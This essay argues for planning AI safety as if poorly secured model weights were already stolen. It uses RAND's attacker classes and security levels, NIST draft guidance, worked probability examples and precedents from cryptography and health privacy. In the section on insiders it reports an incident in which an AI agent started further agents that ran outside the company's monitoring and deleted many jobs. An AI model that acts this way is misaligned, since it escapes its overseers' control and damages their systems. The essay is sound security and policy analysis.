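# Planning AI safety as if poorly secured model weights were already stolen

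## What it means to treat model weights as already stolen

Presumed exposure is a rule for planning the safety of advanced AI models. A developer who follows it judges a model's dangers as if an attacker already had a copy, unless the developer's security is good enough to stop that attacker. The rule can be applied even if no theft has occurred.

The thief would have the model's weights. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well. Everything the model can do afterwards, from translation to finding flaws in software, depends on these weights. They are stored as files, which ran to terabytes for the most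 capable models in 2024, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organisation RAND. Much of the vocabulary used here comes from that study.

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and computing power to run the model. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are word fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. Prices have changed since these 2024 figures, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison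 would hold even if they had changed considerably.

### What a copy leaves behind

Most people who use a model have no access to its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends a request, and the model runs on the developer's servers and returns an answer. Every request passes through those servers, which makes them a natural place for safeguards. The developer can filter questions and answers and block some of them, monitor many conversations for signs of abuse, and ban accounts. It can also update the model or the filters when someone finds a way around them, or withdraw the model if the problems are serious enough.

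All of these are server-side safeguards, so none of them works on a stolen copy. A thief can run the weights on other machines without the developer's filters, and there is no account to ban. The developer can't update the copy, and withdrawing the model stops everyone except the thief from using it. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" "eminently feasible". A reviewer who counts good filters in a model's favor is therefore also assuming, usually without writing it down, that the weights won't be stolen.

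A stolen model still has the safeguards in its weights. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and because that training changes the weights, the copy will at first refuse what the original refused. If the developer kept some dangerous material out of the training data, the copy also starts out without that knowledge. But the thief can train the model further, which may remove the refusals or fill in the missing knowledge.

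The stolen copy doesn't include improvements the developer makes after the theft. The developer's customers get those improvements, but the thief has to steal again or make similar improvements independently.

Two other kinds of loss are often called AI theft. One is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains a different model on them, as Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The original weights never leave the developer, whose filters and bans can still partly limit whoever is asking the questions. The other is theft of research ideas, which gives the thief a better way to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that such ideas can improve several generations of models, but only for someone with the computing power, data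 and engineers to use them, whereas stolen weights are usable at once.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether a developer can protect its weights depends on who tries to steal them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also writing for RAND, reprint both scales, which the table condenses.

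| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones attacking at random | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
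| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
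| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The numbers are rough upper limits for a single operation, and attackers in each class can do whatever those in lower classes can. The budget grows a million-fold from the lowest class to the highest, but the dollar figures in the last two rows probably understate what attackers can do. States reuse standing teams, tools and infrastructure, and RAND warns that one more attack costs them far less than mounting the same attack from scratch. They can also use legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which money does not readily buy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI companies face threats from states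 that no single company can deal with alone.

OC3 includes both a criminal gang with no inside access and a senior researcher who has a staff pass but far less money. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. A developer could therefore defend well against only one of these kinds of attacker, and a claim of "SL3" alone would not show that.

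The same state intelligence service counts as OC4 when it runs an ordinary operation and as OC5 when its government makes the target a top priority. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. Only a handful of operations reach OC5. A developer can only guess how high a priority a given AI model is for a foreign government.

The scale comes from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that run from software flaws to bribery and physical break-in. The experts scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the matching attackers could feasibly use the attack it guards against, and adjusted the resulting sets of defences in further rounds with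 the experts. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the upper part of the scale, which matters most for the worst outcomes.

### What "should probably stop" means

RAND hedges the outcome it describes at each security level. At SL1 to SL4, the system "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them. The SL5 outcome is hedged more heavily, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND doesn't put a percentage on "likely", so one competent reviewer could read it as 60 per cent and another as 95 per cent, and both readings would fit the text.

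RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, but the chance that at least one operation succeeds rises with the number of attempts. A security level that should probably stop one gang may therefore not stop every gang that tries over a model's lifetime. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented figure of 5 per cent per attempt, a single attempt would probably fail, but twenty attempts would give the attackers a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders and attackers both learn from failures, so the formula is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

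RAND also publishes a list of concrete measures as a benchmark for each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such lists as estimated minimum requirements but not a complete standard. A developer that consistently falls short of the SL3 list has reason to doubt that it is at SL3. Meeting every item is some evidence that a developer is at SL3, and the evidence would be better if capable people had tried to break in and failed.

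### The rule applied to one model

Treating model weights as already stolen means assuming that each class of attacker on the scale has them, unless there is evidence that the developer's security would probably stop that attacker. The evidence must be demonstrated security, so the lack of a known theft is not enough.

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and suppose that tests and outside review support the view that its security is at SL3. (The example is close to life: the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below that level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.)

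Suppose a crime syndicate wants to use the model to break into banks. It has ten skilled people and a million dollars, which makes it OC3, so SL3 should probably stop it from stealing the weights. The planner therefore assumes the syndicate has to use the model as a customer, by opening accounts and sending requests through the service. Filters, monitoring and bans all count as protection there, and the remaining risk is whatever harm the syndicate can do despite them.

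A leading state's intelligence service wants the same model. Its standard operations are OC4, with a hundred people, a year and ten million dollars, and SL3 offers no assurance against them. The planner therefore treats the weights as exposed to this attacker, sets the server-side safeguards aside, and asks what the service could do with the model on its own machines, where the refusals might be trained away and nobody else could switch it off. Both judgements apply to the same model at the same time. If the developer reaches SL4, the planner no longer has to assume that a standard operation would get the weights, but would still assume that a top-priority operation by the same state would.

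Weights count as "exposed" whether an attacker already has them or could take them, and the planner need not decide which. Treating the two cases alike is a choice, and the main reason for it is that a developer may never learn of a theft and cannot undo it. The planner still has to ask what each attacker would want the model for. An intelligence service that could run the model unsupervised, for example, may have little interest in robbing banks.

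### The public record of thefts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, apparently knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light in the year since. A Reuters story of 5 December 2026 in the Jerusalem Post describes suspected Chinese break-ins at the CIA and FBI and mentions US lawmaker Ro Khanna's earlier warning about Chinese theft of advanced models, but it names no model whose weights are known to have been stolen. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation, not weight theft.

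By 2024 RAND knew of one leading model, or two on a looser count, whose weights had permanently leaked, and it cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Whether these leaks count as thefts depends partly on how theft is defined. The distinction hardly matters for the rule, because people outside the developer's control ended up with weights the developer could not get back.

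Attempts to get inside the companies have also been reported. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share-sale filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Neither case shows that anyone was specifically seeking model weights or obtained them.

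The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by intelligence services. A criminal group that stole a leading model would have reasons to sell it or to use it in ways that victims notice, so a few years without a confirmed theft are some evidence that criminals have not stolen one. An intelligence service would have every reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the public record would look much the same whether or not an OC4 or OC5 theft had happened.

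## Choosing between presumed exposure and demonstrated security

The public record can't settle whether a state has stolen a model, so a planner has to decide what to assume. One planner might treat the weights as safe until someone produces evidence of a theft, while another might follow presumed exposure and treat poorly secured weights as stolen until someone produces evidence that they weren't. The two could agree on every known fact and still write opposite plans, because they disagree about who has to produce the evidence.

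There are good reasons to ask the developer for evidence that its weights are secure. The developer keeps the access logs, employs the people who can reach the weights, and can hire outsiders to try to break in. It also earns the money the model brings in, while much of the harm from a stolen copy would fall on other people. If weights were presumed secure without evidence, the developer would have little reason to look hard for problems.

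Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers don't have the same access as governments to classified intelligence about foreign hacking. Developers also can't prove that nobody ever copied the weights, however good their logs are. A fair burden of proof has to be one that a careful developer could meet, at least in principle, so demonstrated security is enough to rebut the presumption that the weights were stolen.

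### The rule in print

The closest thing to an official statement of the rule is voluntary draft guidance from NIST, the US government's standards agency. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, first published in 2024) advises developers to "only develop a model that relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk" once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. A model relies on confidentiality if it is safe only because dangerous people can't get the weights. If the risk of theft is still too high, NIST advises adjusting or halting the project.

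This puts the burden on the developer, but it isn't quite presumed exposure. NIST asked developers to combine the model's estimated dangerous capabilities with the estimated probability of theft, and to compare the result with the risk they had decided to accept. A developer who put the probability at 10 per cent could discount the harm accordingly, whereas presumed exposure allows no discount until the security is good enough. The draft's advice on testing is closer to a presumption, because NIST wanted developers to assess what an attacker could do "given access to the weights of a model", with no probability attached.

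NIST released a second draft in January 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) keeps the "only develop" sentence almost word for word but makes it less prominent, moving it from one of the seven main objectives in the 2024 draft to the last of five recommendations under a single practice. It also replaces "model theft" with "unauthorized access", a broader term that includes obtaining code or other information that would substantially help someone recreate the model.

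Another change matters more for the burden of proof. In the first draft, NIST told developers to adjust or halt work until they had the risk of theft under control. In the second, that step applies when a developer "is made aware of an increased risk". A developer who is not made aware of one therefore has no reason under this provision to stop, although the condition on starting work still applies. AI 800-1 seems never to have been finalized. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025.

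Elsewhere the rule is mostly implied. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, writes in its safety policy that the effectiveness of its refusal training and monitoring is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, includes the passage in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Magic concludes that it should particularly emphasize security, but it doesn't say what it would assume about its safeguards if the security fell short.

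*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Some of these arguments depend on the developer always keeping control measures in place, and they fail if someone steals the weights and runs the model without those measures. A reviewer could infer that such an argument is incomplete until the developer has dealt with theft, but the paper sets no default for cases of doubt. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, supplies a premise for the rule by stating that having the weights is "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. It adds that a model can be stolen before anyone has put it to use.

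*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, comes nearest to proposing a default. It calls for a stronger security standard, "based on the precautionary principle", for models that a company uses internally and that pose more risk than its best public model. At a minimum, their security would have to be able to defeat OC4 attackers. This standard sets a default for how much protection a model needs, and presumed exposure adds the assumption that the weights have been stolen while that protection is missing.

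### How much silence is worth

The case for planning as if poorly secured weights were already stolen is that a developer who hasn't noticed a theft has only weak evidence that none occurred. The figures in the calculation here are invented to show how it works.

If 100 developers each face a 20 per cent chance that a certain attacker has stolen their weights, then on average 20 have had their weights stolen and 80 have not. If a developer has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a theft, 8 of the 20 notice and 12 do not. The other 80 have nothing to notice, so 92 developers have seen no sign of theft. Twelve of those 92, or 13 per cent, have had their weights stolen, so a developer that has seen no sign of theft can lower its estimate only from 20 per cent to 13 per cent.

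Better detection greatly lowers the chance that a developer who has heard nothing is a victim. With a 90 per cent chance of noticing, 18 of the 20 victims find out. The other 2 make up about 2 per cent of the 82 developers who have heard nothing.

If *p* is the probability of theft before hearing anything and *d* is the probability of noticing a theft if one occurs, the probability of theft after hearing nothing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The formula leaves out false alarms. When *d* is zero, the probability stays at *p*, because a developer that cannot notice a theft learns nothing from hearing nothing.

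| Estimated chance of theft beforehand | After silence, if the chance of noticing is 10% | If it is 40% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 9.1% |

Nobody has good figures for either input. The chance of noticing a theft depends heavily on what the thief does afterwards. A thief who sold access to the model on the open market would be fairly easy to catch, since the developer could question the copy and compare its answers with the original's. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks selling access would seldom be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, so it wouldn't make money from a public service unless the stolen model was both unreleased and unusually good value. If that is right, the most visible sign of theft would usually be missing.

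An outside reviewer learns even less from silence than the developer does, because a developer who noticed a theft might not announce it. Suppose developers notice 40 per cent of thefts and announce half of those. The reviewer would then hear about only 20 per cent of thefts. If the reviewer initially put the chance that the weights were stolen at 20 per cent, hearing nothing would lower that estimate to about 17 per cent.

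A long period without signs of theft is better evidence that the weights are secure than a short one, but perhaps not by much. If a developer had an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing an old theft in each of three years, it would have a 78 per cent chance of noticing it by the end of the third, and finding nothing would lower the estimated probability of theft from 20 per cent to 5. The years are unlikely to be independent, though, because a thief who leaves no trace in the first year will probably leave none in the third.

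The starting estimate is just as uncertain. War on the Rocks, a US magazine on defence and security, cites an April 2025 report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI found serious weaknesses at every level of model development and judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had some access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at AI companies, including a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when a group of unauthorised users reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither kind of access is the same as having a copy of the weights, but these reports make it hard to defend a starting estimate close to zero for a capable state.

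### When to act as if the weights are exposed

A probability of 13 per cent doesn't tell a developer what to do. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let *C* be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be needless, and *L* the cost of wrongly assuming that the weights are safe. If *p* now stands for the developer's current probability that the weights are exposed, the two choices have these expected costs:

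- take the precaution: (1 − *p*) × *C*
- assume safety: *p* × *L*

The precaution is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the developer should act as if the weights are exposed whenever *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If wrongly assuming safety would be 19 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the cut-off is a 1/20, or 5 per cent, probability of theft. In the earlier example, the developer with a 40 per cent chance of noticing a theft is left with a 13 per cent probability of theft after noticing nothing, so it should take the precaution. For the developer with a 90 per cent chance of noticing, the probability is 2 per cent, so the possibility of a past theft does not justify the precaution. To get from 20 per cent to below 5 per cent solely by noticing no theft, a developer would need about a 79 per cent chance of noticing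 one.

Even if there has been no sign of theft so far, the weights could still be stolen next year. Suppose the second developer also faces a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights during the rest of the model's useful life. The total chance of theft, past or future, is then about 7 per cent, which is over the cut-off again. Even very good detection can't reduce the 5 per cent unless it stops thefts as well as revealing them.

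*L* also has to be the loss that the precaution would prevent. If a precaution would prevent only half of the harm from a stolen model, *L* in this example falls from 19 times *C* to 9.5 times *C*, and the cut-off rises to between 9 and 10 per cent. A precaution that would prevent none of that harm isn't worth taking at any probability.

So the cut-off for a model depends on the precaution. Estimating what a thief could do with the weights takes some staff time and computing power, and avoiding a mistake that way could be worth 99 times as much as the effort, which puts the cut-off at a 1 per cent chance that the weights were stolen. Delaying a release for a year might do a third as much harm as it would avert, which puts the cut-off at 25 per cent. A developer that estimates the chance of theft at 13 per cent should then do the analysis but not delay the release. Presumed exposure is easiest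 to defend as a rule about what to analyse, and it needs more support when the precaution is more burdensome.

A developer that is uncertain about *p* still needs to do the calculation. If its experts think the true figure is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 30 per cent, it should use the average, 15.5 per cent. When *L* is much larger than *C*, even a modest chance that the higher figure is right is enough to justify the precaution. Presuming theft leads to roughly the same decision without the arithmetic, because anyone who wants to assume the weights are safe must first bring *p* down.

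The definition of demonstrated security does not fully match the formula. Evidence that an attacker "would probably fail" might leave a 20 per cent chance of success. If the attacker is certain to try, *p* is 20 per cent, well above a 5 per cent cut-off. It falls to 5 per cent only if the chance of an attempt is 25 per cent or lower. For the most harmful models, a developer could therefore satisfy the usual wording of RAND's security levels and still have reason to plan for theft. A reviewer would do better to ask what percentage the developer means by "probably".

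### Three precedents

Other fields have also had to decide what to assume when a secret may have leaked. Their answers support presumed exposure to different degrees.

One precedent for presuming exposure comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system should not need to be secret, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Armies lose equipment, and cipher operators may be captured or bribed. A good cipher therefore relies on a short secret key that its users can change.

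A model that "relies on confidentiality," in NIST's phrase, is the kind of design Kerckhoffs warned against. Planners shouldn't let safety depend on a secret that is easy to lose and hard to replace. But his remedy, keeping only a replaceable key secret, works poorly for model weights. A cipher remains useful after the enemy learns how it works, because the key is still secret and the users can change it. A thief with a model's weights and the means to run them has the whole capability, and the developer has no key to change. Developers can encrypt their weights, and should follow Kerckhoffs's principle when they do, but encryption protects the file before the theft and doesn't make the model safe afterwards.

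The counterpart in computer security is "assume breach", part of an approach called zero trust. Older office networks had strong outer defenses and largely trusted anyone inside them. Under zero trust, the defender assumes an attacker is already inside, checks every request wherever it comes from, and gives each user and program as little access as possible. Assume breach is the most familiar of the precedents, and an engineer new to presumed exposure may think the two are the same.

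"Assume breach" and presumed exposure concern different moments. In "assume breach", the attacker has entered the network but may not have reached the valuable files, and the defender still hopes to limit the damage and remove the intruder. Presumed exposure starts after the valuable file has left, when it is too late to remove anyone. The older idea, "assume breach", is still useful evidence that expecting a compromise need not lead companies to neglect security. Companies that assume a breach usually spend more on internal barriers, because they no longer expect their outer defenses to hold.

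The closest match in form is the US health privacy rules, which require hospitals, insurers and their contractors to notify patients after a breach of their data. Under 45 CFR 164.402, an access or disclosure that the rules don't permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation, which bears the burden of proof, shows a low probability that the information has been compromised. To show this, it has to consider how sensitive the data were, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

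A 2009 version of this rule required an organisation to give notice only if the incident posed a significant risk of harm. Regulators replaced that test in 2013, partly because they feared that some organisations were setting the threshold for notice much higher than intended. An AI developer that estimates the probability of its own weights being stolen has a similar incentive to keep the estimate low.

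But under the health rule, an organisation doesn't have to prove anything until somebody has opened a record or sent a file without permission. Presumed exposure is much more demanding, because it applies whenever security isn't good enough, even if nothing is known to have happened. The health rule is a closer precedent for the reported Anthropic breach of April 2026. The company would have to show a low probability that the intruders had copied the model as well as used it.

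The health rule's duty to notify covers only "unsecured" information. If a thief steals a laptop of properly encrypted records without the key, the owner doesn't have to notify anyone under the rule. Strong protection put in place beforehand thus overcomes the presumption, and demonstrated security does the same for model weights. Regulators have a settled test for sound encryption, but nobody has one for a system that must keep out a foreign intelligence service while thousands of customers use the model inside it.

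### Objections and replies

One objection to presumed exposure is that it overstates the danger, because attackers who could steal a model may not have done so. An intelligence service with the skill to take a model still has to choose its targets, and this one may not be worth the trouble. A criminal may find it simpler to download an open-weight model.

This is correct as a point about evidence, and a planner can accept it and still follow the rule. The rule exists because a plan has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing, and an attacker's interest can change during that time. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* predicts that institutions with strong hacking abilities will become more interested in AI systems as those systems become more capable. A developer can respond with better security, but only if it notices the new interest before the theft. Good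 evidence that an attacker doesn't want a model should still count. NIST asks developers to consider attackers' motivations along with their sophistication, and a planner who ignores motive will pay for precautions against attackers who would never have tried to steal the model.

A more technical complaint is that a yes-or-no rule discards information. If the cut-off is 5 per cent, a model with a 6 per cent chance of exposure and a model with a 90 per cent chance both count as "exposed", even though the expected harm from the second is 15 times as large if they are equally dangerous. A developer that cut its risk from 90 to 10 per cent would get no credit for a valuable improvement. The probability estimate in NIST's first draft avoids both problems.

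One argument for presuming that weights have been stolen is that estimates of the probability of theft often rest on hardly any evidence. If the cut-off for going ahead is 5 per cent, a developer that wants to proceed has a reason to estimate 4 per cent rather than 6, and no outsider could show that the estimate was wrong. A default presumption of theft is harder to manipulate, and it makes the disagreement explicit because the developer has to name the evidence that justifies departing from it.

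The two methods should probably be combined. The presumption can determine who has to justify a claim of safety and which harms the analysis must include. A probability, given as a range with reasons, can then help developers decide how large a precaution is worth taking. A developer that uses only the presumption will tend to treat every weakness as equally urgent, which matters most when it decides how much to spend on security.

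The objection with the clearest real-world example is that a developer that has to plan as though its weights are gone may see little reason to pay to guard them, or to avoid publishing them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument in 2024. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes him as writing that America's adversaries "are great at espionage" and that most technology companies are far from making theft difficult. He concluded that closing models would not keep them from China and would put US allies and smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The investor Ben Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, goes further and calls the idea that Google and OpenAI can keep secrets "a delusion" because they employ many Chinese nationals, but this is not evidence that any of those employees took anything.

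Zuckerberg's premise is close to presumed exposure, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it, mainly because attackers differ in ability. A criminal gang or a lone hobbyist may be unable to steal weights that a leading state could, but open release would give the weights to all three. It would also disclose them for certain, even if no one would have stolen them.

Part of the argument still holds. If the main danger of a model is what a rival state would do with it, and that state could steal it anyway, keeping the weights closed adds less safety than it seems to. An adversary could also remove a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale, Gekker and colleagues warn. The outcome would then look much like an open release without the developer's preparations. But it is unclear how often a state would give away a model it had worked so hard to steal.

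Meta's shifting positions on open weights suggest that the espionage argument was never its only consideration, since foreign spies' ability to steal models is compatible with all of them. Fortune (2025) reported that, a year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026, while Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefited foreign labs.

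The rule gives developers a reason to improve security rather than neglect it, because those that demonstrate good security may count their server-side safeguards again. A developer that has lost one version of a model also still has reason to protect the next. The incentive is weakest against the most capable attackers. *Certified Safe* draws on RAND's research to warn that even large investments may not stop the best-resourced states. A developer that can't hope to rebut the presumption gets no credit under a yes-or-no rule for making theft slower or less likely, which is another reason to estimate the probability of theft as well.

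Finally, a constant warning may become less effective. The leading companies are at SL3 or just below it, so every model they own counts as exposed to OC4 and OC5 attackers, this year and perhaps for several years. Staff who read "assume the weights are stolen" at the top of every document will soon stop noticing it, and because the warning applies to every model, it doesn't help anyone decide which model to worry about.

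Engineers can design a bridge for a severe earthquake without constant alarm because they build that permanent assumption into the thickness of the columns. Presumed exposure can work the same way if it changes the inputs to a risk estimate and doesn't merely add a warning. It also helps to apply the presumption only where a theft would matter. NIST limits its advice on unauthorised access to models that pose a particular risk of misuse. Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, which could mark where the presumption begins. Below that point, a developer could leave theft to its ordinary security team.

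## Judging exposure separately for each class of attacker

Even for a model dangerous enough to trigger the presumption of theft, whether the weights are exposed depends on the attacker, so the planner needs to list the possible attackers and judge exposure separately for each.

### Four questions about each attacker

RAND's five classes are a reasonable first draft of the list. The planner then splits any class whose members would reach the weights by different routes, and asks four questions about each entry:

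- Skill: could this attacker beat the developer's security with the staff, time and money it probably has?
- Inside access: does it start with a staff pass, a password or a machine that holds the weights?
- Motive: what would it want the model for, and is there an easier way to get the same thing?
- Computing power: could it run a stolen copy, and on what scale?

The planner bases the verdict on the answers about skill and inside access, because weights count as exposed to anyone who could take them. The planner marks the weights "not exposed" to an attacker if good evidence suggests that the attacker would probably fail, "exposed" if the security clearly falls short, and "uncertain" if the evidence is missing or conflicting. The developer has to show that the weights are secure, so the plan treats an uncertain entry like an exposed one. Uncertain entries still get their own label because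 a good test might clear them, whereas exposed entries need better security first.

Motive affects how likely an attacker is to try, so it belongs in the probability of theft and not in the verdict. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. A developer can also strengthen the motive unintentionally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of a document from the company, summarises Anthropic's own account of this effect. Tighter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted use of a model by other means, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

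A thief's computing power limits what they can do with stolen weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, holding one copy takes 13 chips. A criminal gang could buy or rent that many. Running thousands of copies at once to speed up scientific research takes a data centre, which few organisations other than states and large companies have. But a lack of chips shouldn't change a rating from "exposed" to "not exposed", since a thief who can't run a model can still sell it.

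The table applies the four questions to the earlier example, a model that is good at finding software flaws and whose developer has demonstrated SL3 against outside attackers. The entries on motive and computing power are plausible guesses.

| Attacker | Skill and inside access | Likely motive | Computing power | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and small groups (OC1, OC2) | Would very probably fail at SL3 | Fraud, curiosity, status | A few rented chips | Not exposed |
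| Crime syndicates without inside access (OC3) | Would probably fail at SL3 | Break-ins at banks, resale | Enough for some copies | Not exposed |
| Employees who can reach the weights | Depends on internal controls that the SL3 evidence may not cover | Money, a grievance, pressure from a state | Little of their own | Uncertain |
| Staff of cloud partners | Depends on each partner's controls | Money, pressure from a state | Little of their own | Uncertain |
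| State services, standard operations (OC4) | SL3 offers no assurance | Espionage, sabotage, catching up in AI | Data centres | Exposed |
| State services, top-priority operations (OC5) | SL3 offers no assurance | Espionage, sabotage, catching up in AI | Data centres | Exposed |

### Insiders and the staff of cloud partners

RAND's scale puts disgruntled employees and crime syndicates in the same class, but a developer's exposure to each needs to be judged separately. Network defences that stop a syndicate do nothing to stop an employee who works with the weights as part of the job. A developer that pays outsiders to attack its network also learns little about the risk from its own staff.

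*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists some controls that address insiders, including limits on how much data can leave the company's systems and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Two-person approval can stop one dishonest engineer, but not two who cooperate, and perhaps not one who administers the approval system. An insider acting alone has no data centre and may have no buyer, while one recruited or threatened by a foreign service has both. A careful planner therefore lists recruited insiders separately from lone ones, next to the state that would recruit them.

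Cloud partners pose a different problem because developers rent much of their computing power. Copies of the weights may sit in buildings that other companies run, near technicians whom the developer didn't hire and can't fire. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security. The least secure site determines whether the weights should be judged exposed, and every additional site adds some risk even if all are equally secure. If four providers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose a copy would be about 19 per cent.

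Contractors can fall between these groups. In the breach of April 2026, workers at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. The two weeks matter more than the 90 minutes for judging exposure, because a developer can't respond to a breach until it knows about it.

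AI systems now belong on the list too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to search its development logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, among whom it counts AI systems. In one incident in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started further agents that worked outside the company's monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. An agent that had quietly copied a file would have left no such damage to notice. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident.

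### Which attackers matter for which danger

A planner doesn't need to consider every class of attacker for every danger. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, pairs four dangerous capabilities with the people who might misuse them, either as customers or after stealing the model. The right-hand column of the table roughly matches those people to RAND's classes and isn't part of the policy.

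| Capability | Whose misuse matters | Protection that Anthropic recommends | Approximate RAND class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | OC1 and OC2 |
| Replacing the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers | OC3 and OC4 |
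| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access on which people rely heavily | The AI systems themselves | Restrictions, code review and monitoring inside the company | None |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Anyone, including groups with the backing of top-tier states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4, plus strong internal controls | OC4 and OC5 |

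The relevant attacker depends on what the model can do, because different attackers gain from different abilities. Someone with a science degree and no laboratory experience could gain a lot from expert help with known weapons, while a state with its own weapons programme would gain little. A model that can do the work of a whole research team is worth most to someone with thousands of chips to run it on, so the most likely thief is a state. SL3 security could therefore be adequate for a model that can only help amateurs but far too weak for one that can automate research.

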